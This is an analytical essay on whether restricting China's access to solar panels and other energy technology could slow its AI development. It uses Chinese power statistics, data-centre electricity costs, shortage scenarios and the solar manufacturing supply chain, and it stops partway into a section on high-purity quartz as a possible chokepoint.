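# Could restricting China's access to solar power and other energy technology slow AI development?

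## What the question asks, and where China's electricity comes from

Developers train AI models and run them for users in data centres, which are buildings that hold thousands of computers and draw power day and night. The most important hardware inside is the AI accelerator, a chip built for the calculations that AI needs. Because these chips need electricity, a country short of it might build AI more slowly than a country with plenty. This is the reasoning behind energy controls, which are government rules that stop a rival from buying energy equipment, fuel or the know-how to make them. Here the rival is China, and solar is the obvious equipment to start with because it accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in Chinese power generation in 2025.

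A government could restrict China's access to energy technology in several ways. It could block sales of finished equipment, such as solar panels, gas turbines or reactor parts. It could block sales of the machines and materials used to make that equipment, which would affect future power plants but not existing ones. It could also block sales of natural gas, oil, coal or uranium, which could quickly affect existing plants if China has too little fuel of its own. The usual legal tool is the export control, which requires a company to get a government licence before selling listed goods or technology abroad.

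Or it could restrict imports of what China makes, through a tariff, a minimum price or a ban. Chinese manufacturers would lose customers, but Chinese data centres would lose no electricity, and more unsold panels might stay in China, where they would then be cheaper. Hendel and Desrochers (2026), in *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear*, reported in August that the Trump administration was weighing an import ban that might extend to Chinese equipment for AI data centres. Whatever the security case for such a ban, it would be American builders who had to find other parts.

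### How a data centre uses electricity

Most of a data centre's electricity powers the servers, and most of the rest is used to remove the heat they give off. Cooling takes 27% of the total, according to Global Neighbours' *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China's Power Grid*. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity the whole building uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1 would mean that all the electricity went to computing. China's average PUE fell from 1.7 in 2016 to 1.48 in 2023, when each kilowatt-hour of computing still needed another 0.48 kilowatt-hours for cooling and other equipment.

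Operators can do much better than that. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the consultancy Rystad Energy, reports that new projects in China's national computing hubs must reach 1.2, and that the best facilities in the world reach 1.04 to 1.07 in favourable climates. Going from 1.48 to 1.2 lets the same power supply run about 23% more computing. An operator short of electricity could make that improvement before it had to switch off any chips.

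The type of load is also changing. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Energy demand from AI* projects that electricity use in servers with accelerators will grow by 30% a year worldwide to 2030, compared with 9% for conventional servers. Accelerators working in step can make a building's demand jump, and Global Neighbours' *China's AI boom is rewiring its power grid* mentions spikes of more than five times the normal load. A data centre therefore needs enough power at each instant as well as enough energy over the year. The article quotes Wang Zesen, a grid researcher, who says that the computing industry tends to talk about energy over time while grid operators worry about the instant. Solar panels can add a great deal to the yearly total, but they supply no power at night without batteries.

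A similar distinction applies to power plants. Capacity is the most that a plant can produce at one moment, in gigawatts (GW). Generation is what it produces over time, in terawatt-hours (TWh). A 1 GW plant running at full output for all 8,760 hours of a year would generate 8.76 TWh. Nuclear plants come fairly close to that, but most other plants fall far short. Chinese plants of all kinds averaged the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full output, a little over a third of the year, according to People's Daily.

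### What generates China's power

The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) has the official figures for 2025. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Source | Capacity, end of 2025 (GW) | Generation, 2025 (TWh) | Share of generation | TWh per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal (mostly coal) | 1,539 | 6,327 | 59.8% | 4.1 |
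| Hydro | 448 | 1,462 | 13.8% | 3.3 |
| Solar | 1,202 | 1,173 | 11.1% | 1.0 |
| Wind | 640 | 1,128 | 10.7% | 1.8 |
| Nuclear | 62 | 485 | 4.6% | 7.8 |
| All sources | 3,891 | 10,575 | 100% | 2.7 |

A gigawatt of solar yielded about a quarter as much electricity as a gigawatt of thermal plant. The table slightly understates the yield of solar and wind, because panels and turbines that came online late in the year count fully as capacity but had little time to generate. Headlines about Chinese solar capacity can therefore exaggerate how much electricity it supplies. Wind and solar together made up 47.3% of capacity at the end of 2025 but 22% of the year's output (Xinhua, *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025*, 2026).

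China's official statistics do not separate coal from gas. *Power Surge*, a chapter of the annual report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress, puts coal at 55% of generation in 2024 and gas at only 2%. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* puts coal at about 60.5%. Coal's exact share is therefore uncertain by a few points, but it is more than half by either estimate. *China* (2026), by the energy research group Ember, puts all fossil fuels at 58% in 2025, down from about 62% in 2024.

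China is adding to this fleet at an unprecedented pace. It added 543 GW of capacity in 2025, and since 2021 it has added more than the United States has in its whole history, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article. Wind and solar made up 438 GW of the 2025 additions. *去年全国风光发电量增长25%* (Liao, 2026) reports that renewable plants generated 519 TWh more than in 2024, enough to cover the entire 516 TWh rise in national demand. According to Ember, coal-fired output fell by 71 TWh, the first drop since 2015.

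Chinese growth now depends on solar panels at the margin, but China still has its coal plants, and the USCC puts their average utilisation at 55%. If utilisation rose by ten percentage points across the whole thermal fleet, it would generate about 1,350 TWh more a year, which is more than every solar panel in China produced in 2025. This rough calculation ignores maintenance, local grid limits and the cost of the coal, but it suggests that losing new solar would mean higher costs and dirtier air for China well before it left anyone without power.

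The research firm BloombergNEF expects China to add more than 3.4 terawatts (3,400 GW) of generating capacity over five years, almost six times its forecast for the United States. That averages 680 GW a year, well above the record set in 2025, and additions have slowed in 2026. WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026) reports that total capacity reached 4.16 terawatts at the end of October, up 10.9% on a year earlier, which implies a gain of about 410 GW in twelve months. New solar came to about 124 GW in the first ten months, according to pv magazine's *China hits 1.33 TW of cumulative solar capacity* (2026), compared with roughly 314 GW in all of 2025. The forecast may well prove too high. Even with slower additions, the average plant ran 214 fewer hours from January to October than in the same months of 2025. Part of that drop comes from the growing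 share of solar, which runs fewer hours than other plants, but it still suggests that China isn't running out of generating equipment.

### How much of it data centres use

China used 10,400 TWh of electricity in 2025, more than twice as much as the United States, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). Industry and construction used about 64% of it, based on figures in the Hangzhou government's *China's total power use exceeds 10 trillion kWh in 2025* (2026). Selvaraju and colleagues put data centres at 1.2% of demand, with 32 GW of installed capacity, and forecast 60 GW, 289 TWh and 2.3% of demand by 2030. AI and other high-performance computing account for 39% of data-centre capacity in 2026, rising to 48% by 2030. AI therefore probably uses under 1% of China's electricity today.

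Other forecasters differ widely:

- BloombergNEF expects data centres to take 2% of Chinese demand in 2030, against almost 7% in the United States.
- The USCC cites projections of 300 to 600 TWh, or at most 4.6%.
- Wood Mackenzie's *China's AI boom to drive data centre power demand to 774 TWh*, from another energy consultancy, has 6% by 2030 and 17% by 2060.

Some of the gap between forecasts comes from what each forecaster counts. Selvaraju and colleagues add up the projects that companies have already announced and expect more to follow, so their figure is better read as a minimum. Estimates of recent consumption also differ, with the USCC's figure for 2024 (166 TWh, 1.7%) higher than Rystad's for 2025. In the high forecast, from Wood Mackenzie, consumption quadruples to 774 TWh by 2030, an increase of about 580 TWh. Chinese demand from all users grew by nearly that much in 2025 alone.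 Solar output grew by about 334 TWh that year, which is more than Rystad expects all Chinese data centres to consume in 2030.

Data centres use such a small share of China's electricity that the government could also easily protect their supply. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 makes them a strategic priority, and if power ran short, officials could ration electricity to aluminium smelters or cement works first.

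Chinese data centres run mainly on coal, not solar. Most are in the east of the country, and they get nearly 70% of their electricity from coal, nearly 20% from renewables and close to 10% from nuclear plants, according to the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*. New projects in the eight national hubs must buy at least 80% renewable power, but their operators mostly comply by buying green certificates, which require no physical link to a wind or solar farm. Their electricity still comes mainly from the ordinary grid.

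### The difficulty in the premise

According to the Communiqué, China made 833 GW of solar cells in 2025, more than two and a half times the solar capacity it added at home. It doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, so a foreign refusal to sell it panels would change nothing. Much the same is true of other energy equipment. The USCC describes China as the dominant exporter of wind turbine parts as well as solar panels, the leading producer of lithium-ion batteries, a leading producer of transformers, and the world leader in building coal plants and nuclear reactors. If any country can restrict access to solar technology, it is China. In *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, Chan (2026) reported in October on Chinese export restrictions that cover solar power as well as AI and chips.

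China has become more dependent on imported oil and gas since 2012, but it uses very little of either to generate electricity. Its power stations do burn coal, but China mines enough to meet its own needs and imports some only because imported coal is cheaper. The USCC adds that the shift from oil and gas to electricity makes China better able to withstand energy sanctions. A case for energy controls would therefore have to rest on particular machines, materials or components that China still buys abroad and could not soon replace.

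### Who has raised energy as a lever

Many prominent people have said that energy will help decide the contest in AI. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds data centres in the United States, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that "the limiting factor for AI deployment is fundamentally electrical power", but made an exception for China. A month earlier, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that China has twice as much energy as the United States. *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes the technology analyst Rui Ma, who found on a tour of Chinese AI hubs that people there regard power supply as a "solved problem". In the same article, the electricity specialist David Fishman says that China has at least twice the capacity it needs. He appears to be counting solar and wind at full capacity, which overstates the spare capacity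 on a windless evening, but his point that idle coal plants could cover a surge in AI demand does not depend on that.

All of these remarks concern an American shortage. Developers in the United States use "time to power" to mean the wait between deciding to build a data centre and having electricity for it. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution told Bloomberg that this wait now sets the pace more than chip supply does. Fishman calls grid connection "a non-issue in China". The case for energy controls depends on someone being able to impose on Chinese companies the constraint that American companies face.

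Discussions of AI safety also include a domestic version of the idea, in which a government requires large data centres to disclose what they run, or agree to emergency shutdowns, before they can connect to the grid. This gives a government leverage only over data centres on its own territory, so the United States could not use it to control data centres in China.

A search of news since September 2026 found no government or research institute proposing energy controls on China to slow its AI, though older or more obscure work may contain such a proposal. Washington required licences in 2025 for nuclear parts and ethane bound for China, but current American policy on Chinese AI targets computing. A Commerce Department rule issued in November 2026, described in VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, limits how much advanced computing power Chinese companies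 can rent abroad. Brookings' *Interwoven frontiers*, an essay on energy and AI in US-China competition, covers investment, grid security and technical standards. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group on the future of US technology controls, presents a choice between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls on "chips and compute".

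## How much costlier or scarcer electricity would slow AI in China

Energy controls could affect Chinese AI developers by making electricity more expensive or physically scarce. Higher prices would give each developer somewhat less compute (the amount of calculation available for training or running models) for the same money, but electricity is a small part of what compute costs. A physical shortage would have a much larger effect, because some chips would sit idle no matter what their owners offered to pay for power.

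### Electricity's share of the cost of compute

Nvidia's H100, an accelerator that first shipped in 2022, is a convenient example because there is good data on its power use and rental price. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports that a server with eight H100s draws 7.3 kW on average while training a model, or 0.91 kW per chip. China requires new large data centres to keep their total power use, including cooling and other overheads, to 1.25 times that of their computing equipment (a PUE of 1.25), which brings the total to 1.14 kW per chip. Industrial electricity in China averaged about 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, according to China Briefing, so running the chip for an hour costs about 10 cents in electricity.

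Renting the chip for that hour costs far more. The research firm SemiAnalysis' index of H100 rental prices was $2.82 an hour in mid-November 2026 (SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*). Electricity is therefore about 3.6% of the price of an hour of compute, and doubling the electricity price would add 10 cents.

The rental price in this estimate comes from cloud companies around the world, and Chinese customers may pay a different price. It also includes the provider's profit, so electricity is a larger share of costs for a company that owns its chips. The research organisation Epoch AI has modelled a one-gigawatt American data centre full of newer Nvidia systems, which costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year. The model's inputs (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.14 and an average load of 71%) imply that energy accounts for about $590,000 of that, or 7%.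 The share falls to about 4.5% if the chips last only three years and rises to about 8.4% if they last seven, because a longer life spreads the purchase price over more years.

### From higher costs to lost time

It helps to convert a cost rise into time. Suppose that the compute a developer can afford grows by a factor of g each year, and that the developer can't raise its budget when electricity gets dearer. If the cost of compute rises by a fraction r, the budget buys only 1/(1 + r) as much compute as it otherwise would at every date. The developer still reaches any given level of compute, but only after a delay of d years in which growth makes up the loss, so g^d = 1 + r. Solving for d gives:

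d = ln(1 + r) / ln(g)

At g = 5, a 3% rise causes a delay of about 7 days, and an 8% rise causes a delay of about 17. The doubled electricity price in the H100 example causes a delay of 8 days. If the price then stays the same, the delay doesn't grow, so a developer that is eight days behind in the first year is still eight days behind in the fifth.

Fivefold yearly growth is a fast rate to assume. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports Epoch AI's finding that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubles every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year. At that rate, the 3.6% rise would cause a delay of 14 days. If Chinese compute only doubled each year, the delay would be 18 days.

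Assuming a fixed budget probably overstates the delay, since a company that wants the compute can usually spend another 3.6%. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose roughly 40%, from $1.45–1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to a surge in demand. Customers still rented everything on offer, even though the increase was about eleven times the effect of doubling the electricity price.

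A deeper problem with the fixed budget is that Chinese developers are short of chips more than money. A company that already has its chips loses more by switching them off than by paying for expensive power. If an hour on an H100 is worth $2.82, the chip is worth running until electricity costs about $2.47 per kilowatt-hour, which is 28 times the average Chinese industrial price. Up to that point, a higher price would cost the operator money but would not reduce the compute it already has.

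### The same calculation for Huawei systems

Domestic accelerators need more energy per calculation, so electricity should matter more to the companies that use them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips, costs about $8 million and draws about 600 kW, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. ChinaTalk estimates that a 400 MW Chinese data centre full of these systems would cost $4.2 billion for hardware, $2.4 billion for construction and $350 million for electricity over three years, which makes electricity 5% of the total.

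That estimate assumes a price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and an average load of 60%. Under the harsher assumptions of the H100 example (8.8 cents, a PUE of 1.25 and an average draw of 86% of the maximum), one CloudMatrix would use about $1.5 million of electricity in three years, and electricity's share of the total cost would rise to about 11%. The share would reach 14% if the building lasted fifteen years, because only a fifth of its cost would then fall on this set of chips. Including staff, maintenance and interest, which these figures leave out, would lower the share.

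Chinese electricity prices also vary a good deal. A computing park in Zhongwei, in the north-west, expects to pay 0.36 yuan (about 5.2 cents) per kilowatt-hour once a new wind and solar project is complete, according to Global Neighbours. GlobalPetrolPrices' *China electricity prices* lists 11.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for businesses in June 2025. The table below shows the effect of doubling each price.

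| Case | Electricity's share of cost | Delay at g = 5 | Delay at g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, cheap western power (5.2 cents, PUE 1.2) | 2.0% | 5 days | 8 days |
| H100, central case | 3.6% | 8 days | 14 days |
| Huawei, ChinaTalk's inputs | 5.0% | 11 days | 20 days |
| US site with newer Nvidia systems, Epoch AI's inputs | 7.0% | 15 days | 27 days |
| Huawei, 8.8 cents and heavier use | 10.6% | 23 days | 40 days |
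| H100, every input unfavourable (11.5 cents, PUE 1.48, $1.45 per chip-hour) | 10.7% | 23 days | 41 days |
| Huawei, heavier use, building lasts 15 years | 14.3% | 30 days | 53 days |

The longest delay in the table is under two months, even though doubling the price is already a severe assumption.

Answering users' requests doesn't take much electricity either. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and processing a million takes 0.1 to 0.3 kilowatt-hours, according to an engineer quoted in Caixin Global's *Expert Calls for Electricity Computing Integration to Build China's AI Edge* (2026). The article gives Chinese electricity prices of 0.3 to 0.7 yuan per kilowatt-hour, so that electricity costs at most about 3 US cents.

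### Do Chinese chips cancel out cheap Chinese power?

*AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, by the technology analyst Rui Ma, translates an estimate by Weijin Research that compares the CloudMatrix with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators. The CloudMatrix uses 1.87 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per calculation, 2.31 times the Nvidia rack's 0.81. Weijin Research puts electricity at 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour for subsidised Chinese data centres, 0.62 times the 9.1 cents it gives for American industry. At those prices, the electricity for each calculation costs 1.42 times as much on the CloudMatrix in China as on the Nvidia rack in the US.

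So the Chinese cost is about 140% *of* the American cost, as in Ma's summary. The translated article also contains the phrase "140% more", which would mean 2.4 times as much, but the inputs don't support that.

The 1.42 ratio is sensitive to its inputs. Using the average industrial price of 8.8 cents instead of the subsidised price raises it to 2.2. Weijin Research also leaves out cooling, and a PUE of 1.25 in China against 1.14 in the United States would raise the original ratio to about 1.56. The comparison uses theoretical peak speed, but many AI workloads depend more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, where the CloudMatrix does relatively better. Measured by memory bandwidth, using ChinaTalk's specifications, its electricity costs only about 1.2 times as much.

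The price difference adds little to the total cost of compute. If electricity is 7% of the cost of an American data centre, paying 42% more for it raises the total by about 3%, which equates to a delay of a week by the formula above. According to a Financial Times report described by Trivium China (2025), local governments also subsidise the electricity of AI data centres, in some cases by up to half. Zuhair's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the 'Terrible' Power Efficiency* links the subsidies to domestic chips being 30% to 50% less power-efficient, by his estimate, than Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market.

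If the price of electricity doubled, a subsidy covering half the bill would cancel the increase. Subsidising all of China's data centres this way, including those not used for AI, would cost about $11 billion a year at 2025 consumption. Analysts at Bernstein expect Chinese companies to invest $147 billion in AI in 2027, according to Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*, so the state could afford to protect them from even a very large price rise.

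Efficiency matters much more when power is limited. ChinaTalk estimates that a 400 MW building could hold enough GB200 racks for about 248,000 petaFLOPS (one petaFLOPS is a million billion calculations per second), but only enough of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems for about 128,000, or roughly half the compute. Huawei could accept the lower efficiency because China has abundant power, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* argues that such a design makes sense for a country without a power constraint. The best argument for energy controls is probably that a real shortage would stop China from using cheap, plentiful electricity to make up for worse chips.

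### Why waiting costs more than expensive power

Newkirk and colleagues set out to compare ways of powering an American data centre that take different lengths of time to build. Power engineers normally compare options by levelised cost, which is everything a power supply costs over its life divided by the electricity it delivers, with later years discounted. That measure ignores the months or years before the power arrives. The study therefore adds the value of the compute that a developer loses while it waits:

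value of lost compute = idle chips × idle hours × hourly rental price

speed-adjusted cost of energy = (construction + running costs + value of lost compute) / electricity delivered

Newkirk and colleagues use a rental price of $2.40 per chip-hour, which they treat as the least a chip can be worth, since an owner with no better use for it could rent it out. At that price, a site with 100,000 H100s loses $2.1 billion for every year it waits. A year of electricity for those chips would cost about $88 million with the Chinese inputs used earlier, so one month of waiting costs about as much as two years of electricity.

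On ordinary levelised cost, a grid connection is usually the cheapest option. But in the study it takes between two and a half and five years, depending on the state, compared with about four years for a private gas plant and two for a private solar plant with batteries. Power from a well-designed solar and battery system in West Texas costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, about three times the Chinese industrial average. Once Newkirk and colleagues count the compute lost to these delays, solar with batteries is the cheapest option in 85% of American locations, or 55% if gas plants take only three years.

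A developer that sees the wait coming can postpone buying the chips or install them elsewhere, so it would lose less than their full rental value. The ranking also depends on what compute is worth. In the median location, solar ranks above the grid only if a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61. Recent rental prices are well above that, but one-year contracts were near it in late 2025.

The study models only the United States, and its result comes from American waiting times. Waits in China are much shorter. Flowers and Thompson report in *Powering China's data centres* that Chinese buyers wait 48 weeks for a domestically made transformer, while American buyers wait 143 weeks on average. An onshore wind farm takes two years to develop in China and five in the United States, and a large solar plant takes half as long in China as in the United States. To slow Chinese developers the way American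 developers are slowed, a foreign government would have to create years of delay where there is now little or none. Newkirk and colleagues mention a similar risk for American builders, since an interruption in the supply of solar panels or battery materials would delay the projects they recommend.

### How close China is to a shortage

China as a whole seems to be moving away from a shortage. Goldman Sachs analysts expect it to have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, according to Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (2025). That would be three times what they expect all the world's data centres to need, and more than six times the 60 GW of Chinese data centres in the Rystad forecast. If the spare capacity includes the normal reserve, not all of it would be available to new users. Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026)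 puts the usual target for that reserve at 15% or more.

The forecast also depends on how fast China keeps adding generating capacity. The official plan for 2026 to 2030 aims for another 1,500 GW, two-thirds of it renewable, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. That averages 300 GW a year, well below the record set in 2025 and less than half of BloombergNEF's forecast. It would still be a lot of new capacity, given that data centres need perhaps 30 GW more.

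Prices also suggest that electricity is plentiful. When power runs short, it becomes expensive on the spot market, where generators sell electricity for immediate use. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *2026 China Power Market Outlook* that average spot prices in most Chinese markets in 2025 were below the local benchmark for coal power, by between 9.2% (Ningxia) and 59.2% (Guangxi). Prices were above the benchmark in two markets, by at most 3.1%. Contract prices for 2026 also fell, by 17% in Jiangsu and 5% in Guangdong, according to Rigzone's *China Industrial Hubs to Trim Power Prices*.

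Low electricity prices are imperfect evidence of spare capacity. Coal prices fell by 19% in 2025, which would have lowered electricity prices even if spare capacity hadn't changed. Some of the new electricity markets also still work badly. In Heilongjiang, forecasting errors contributed to a long run of zero prices in December.

China also wastes some of the electricity it could generate. In the first half of 2025, grid operators curtailed (switched off) 6.6% of solar output because the grid couldn't carry or use it, up from 3.9% a year earlier (Reuters). In Tibet the figure was 34%. If the national rate held for the whole year, China lost about 83 TWh of solar power, roughly two-thirds of what all its data centres used. Losing a few new solar farms in places with high curtailment would have little effect on data centres, since part of the farms' output would have gone unused.

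Data centres may struggle to use the power that China curtails, though, because the best sites for wind and solar are in the west and north, far from most data centres. Flowers and Thompson, of Wood Mackenzie, expect data centres in Hebei, Shanghai and Zhejiang to need 148 TWh by 2030, nearly a third of the 479 TWh they forecast for all data centres in China. The country could have hundreds of gigawatts to spare while Shanghai runs short on a hot evening. The government plans to raise the capacity of its west-to-east transmission programme above 420 GW by 2030.

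China has also tried moving data centres through a programme called Eastern Data, Western Compute, which encourages operators to build near cheap power and send data over fibre-optic cables. But Reuters reports that transfers were too slow for tasks that need an instant response, and that some data centres in western China ran at about 20% of capacity. Caixin Global puts the utilisation of Chinese AI chips below 30%. The two figures may measure different things, but both are well under the government's target of 60% for data centres. An operator with idle chips and no customers for them loses nothing when power is short. If the chip figure is right, doubling utilisation would add far more compute than doubling the electricity price could remove.

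### How far supply would have to fall

If a developer can't power 10% of its chips, it loses 10% of its compute, which is equivalent to an 11% rise in cost. At g = 5, that puts it 24 days behind. With half its chips idle, it falls 157 days behind, or about five months. A severe shortage could therefore cause a substantial delay if data centres lost the same share of their power as other users.

Data centres probably wouldn't have to use less electricity if China's supply fell. They used 1.2% of the country's electricity in 2025, so if the government served them before all other customers, national supply could fall by 98.8% before they went short. In Flowers and Thompson's forecast for 2030, data centres take about 3.5% of all generation, so supply could fall by about 96.5%. Wood Mackenzie's higher forecast of 774 TWh puts their share at 6%, so supply could fall by 94%. No government would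 go that far, because it would mean cutting off homes, hospitals and water pumps to keep data centres running.

A more realistic rationing rule would supply homes, farms and services, including data centres, before industry and construction. Industry and construction use about 64% of China's electricity, so supply could fall by up to 64% before the protected group lost any. A smaller cut would still affect AI, because it depends on coal mines and chip factories, which are also industrial users.

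Both calculations use annual national totals, which can hide short, local shortages. A province can run short for a few hours when its power lines are full, and the government can't solve that by shutting a smelter a thousand kilometres away. Most data centres have batteries and generators for brief interruptions, and a training run can restart from a saved copy, so a few evenings of shortages would delay it by days at most. To set Chinese AI back by months, a shortage would have to last for months in the main computing provinces and be so severe that officials could no longer protect data centres.

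### If chips become plentiful

The main counterargument is that electricity looks abundant in China only because chips are scarce, and that power will become the limit once Chinese factories make enough chips. Trivium China expects construction of AI infrastructure to accelerate sharply when the chip supply improves.

China's grid already shows signs of strain. Internet data services used 46.2% more electricity in January and February 2026 than a year earlier, according to China Daily (2026). AsiaOne's *China's push for green power use in AI projects faces hurdles* (2026) reports that peak demand from AI data centres is hard to forecast and that grid operators are wary of the added risk. Experts quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026) want data centres to move non-urgent work to hours with plenty of wind and sun, to relieve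 growing pressure on the grid.

The efficiency gap may also widen. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's prospects. If the gap widens, China would need more and more power to match the work the United States gets from each megawatt.

For now, though, the chips need little of China's power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and that shortages of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, are limiting production. If each chip draws as much as one in Huawei's CloudMatrix system, including cooling, the year's output needs about 3 GW. All the AI chips that the world's major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW (Epoch AI). If China owned them all and ran them around the clock, they would use about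 2.5% of its 2025 electricity.

Electricity would be a greater constraint if China had far more AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output for 2026 is equivalent to about 23 million H100s, and Huawei's to 880,000. To match Nvidia, China would have to make about 39 million Ascend chips in a year and find about 77 GW to run them. They would use around 580 TWh a year, slightly more than the growth in all Chinese electricity demand in 2025. China could meet that demand once, but adding as much again every year would be a serious strain, and foreign control over some essential piece of power equipment might then matter a great deal.

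China may not reach that point nationally until the 2030s. It would take about 205 million Ascend chips to use up the 400 GW of spare capacity that Goldman Sachs expects. If Huawei doubled its output every year from 2026, close to its recent pace, it would reach that total in 2033. This estimate leaves out imported chips, which would make the date earlier, and power plants built after 2030, which would make it later. Some areas would run short of power sooner, particularly near the coast. But if a government imposed energy controls today, China could have years to work around them before electricity limited AI nationally.

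## Solar panels and the factories that make them

China makes far more solar panels than it installs, so a control on solar power would have to target the machines and materials that Chinese factories use to make the panels.

Making a silicon panel takes four stages. A chemical plant purifies silicon into polysilicon. A furnace melts the polysilicon and draws it into a crystal, which wire saws cut into thin wafers. A cell factory treats each wafer so that sunlight drives a current through it, then prints metal contacts on the surface. A module factory wires the cells together and seals them behind glass. At the solar farm, an inverter converts the panels' direct current into the alternating current the grid uses.

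### China's share of each stage

The output figures below come from Greentech Lead's *China Solar PV Market Hits Record 317 GW in 2025*, which draws on the trade association SolarPower Europe. The American figures are estimates by the consultancy Intertek CEA, reported in Joule Post's *US Solar Module Price Floor Hits US$0.38 per Watt* (2026).

| Stage | Chinese output, 2025 | China's share of world output | US capacity, 2026 |
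|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 1.34 million tonnes | about 90% (2024) | 23 GW |
| Wafers | 680 GW | 95–98% | 24 GW |
| Cells | 660 GW | 87% | 32 GW |
| Modules | 620 GW | 80% | 92 GW |

The polysilicon share is from the IEA's *Recent trends*, the wafer share from Asia Times and the module share from a presentation by the market analyst Kaizuka (2026). The cell share is Chinese output divided by the world total of 757 GW in TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets*. Estimates differ by a few points; the IEA, for example, puts the wafer share at 90% in 2024. China's official figure for cells, 833 GW, is higher than the 757 GW world total, so the official statistics must count cells differently. The industry's figures are therefore a better basis for shares.

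China may have an even greater lead in the machines that make solar cells. Reuters reported in April 2026 that the ten largest suppliers of this equipment are all Chinese. Tesla wants to build 100 GW of solar manufacturing in the United States and was looking to buy $2.9 billion of equipment from Chinese suppliers. One of them, Suzhou Maxwell Technologies, makes machines for heterojunction cells, an advanced design that places a silicon wafer between very thin layers of silicon to capture more of the electrons that sunlight releases. Since even a company with Tesla's money was looking to buy Chinese machines, Western governments probably have few better ones to withhold from China.

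The countries that might impose a control also make little solar equipment themselves. Wafer production has effectively disappeared from the European Union, according to Enerdata's *Global solar PV market trends 2026*, and most new American cell lines won't reach stable production until 2028. pv magazine Australia's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026) summarises IEA modelling of what would happen if the rest of the world lost Chinese exports. Factories outside China could in theory have met most of the demand for finished panels in 2024, but less than a quarter of it at one or more earlier manufacturing steps. A government that started a trade war over solar equipment would therefore be vulnerable to Chinese retaliation.

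### How much production China could lose

Chinese solar factories have a lot of spare capacity. By the end of 2025, the world's factories could make more than 1,460 GW of modules a year, about twice the 706 GW they shipped that year, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. (The ITRPV is a yearly technology survey by the German engineering association VDMA.) With so much overcapacity, prices collapsed, and the ten largest manufacturers lost $4.5 billion in 2024. China's five largest solar companies cut their combined workforce by over 30% in a year, according to Power Peak Digest.

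Chinese companies and officials now want to close factories. PV Tech's *The PV Review, 2025* describes discussions about a $7 billion fund that would buy and shut a third of the country's polysilicon capacity. The world's polysilicon plants can supply more than 1,230 GW of panels a year. If 90% of that capacity is in China, closing a third of China's share would still leave it enough for about 740 GW of panels a year, more than the wafers China made in 2025.

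China also exports many of its panels, so it could lose some production without installing less at home. *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026), from the IEA's solar power research programme (IEA PVPS), estimates that China installed 415 GW in 2025. The official figure is about 100 GW lower, probably because it counts the power that solar farms can send to the grid, while industry figures count the rated power of the panels. Even if the higher figure is right, China could have lost a third of its panel output and still met its own demand.

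The margin has grown since then. SolarPower Europe expects Chinese installations to fall by 24% in 2026 (PV Tech's *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity*), which would reduce domestic demand to about 315 GW, half of 2025 output. That forecast now looks high, given how few panels China installed in the first ten months of the year. To reduce Chinese solar installations, a control would have to stop more than half of the industry's production and keep it stopped until warehouse stocks ran out.

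### What Chinese factories still buy abroad

Losing access to a few foreign inputs could still disrupt Chinese solar factories. The main suppliers are well known in the industry, but for nearly all of these inputs, the share that Chinese factories buy from them is uncertain. The delays suggested here are therefore rough judgements.

**High-purity quartz** is probably the best candidate for a chokepoint. Wafer makers melt silicon at over 1,400°C in quartz bowls called crucibles. The hot silicon slowly dissolves the bowl, and any impurities in the quartz end up in the silicon crystal. The bowl's inner layer therefore has to be made from exceptionally pure quartz sand. The best-known source is a small area around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where Sibelco and The Quartz Corp run the mines. The United States could stop exports from these mines by itself.

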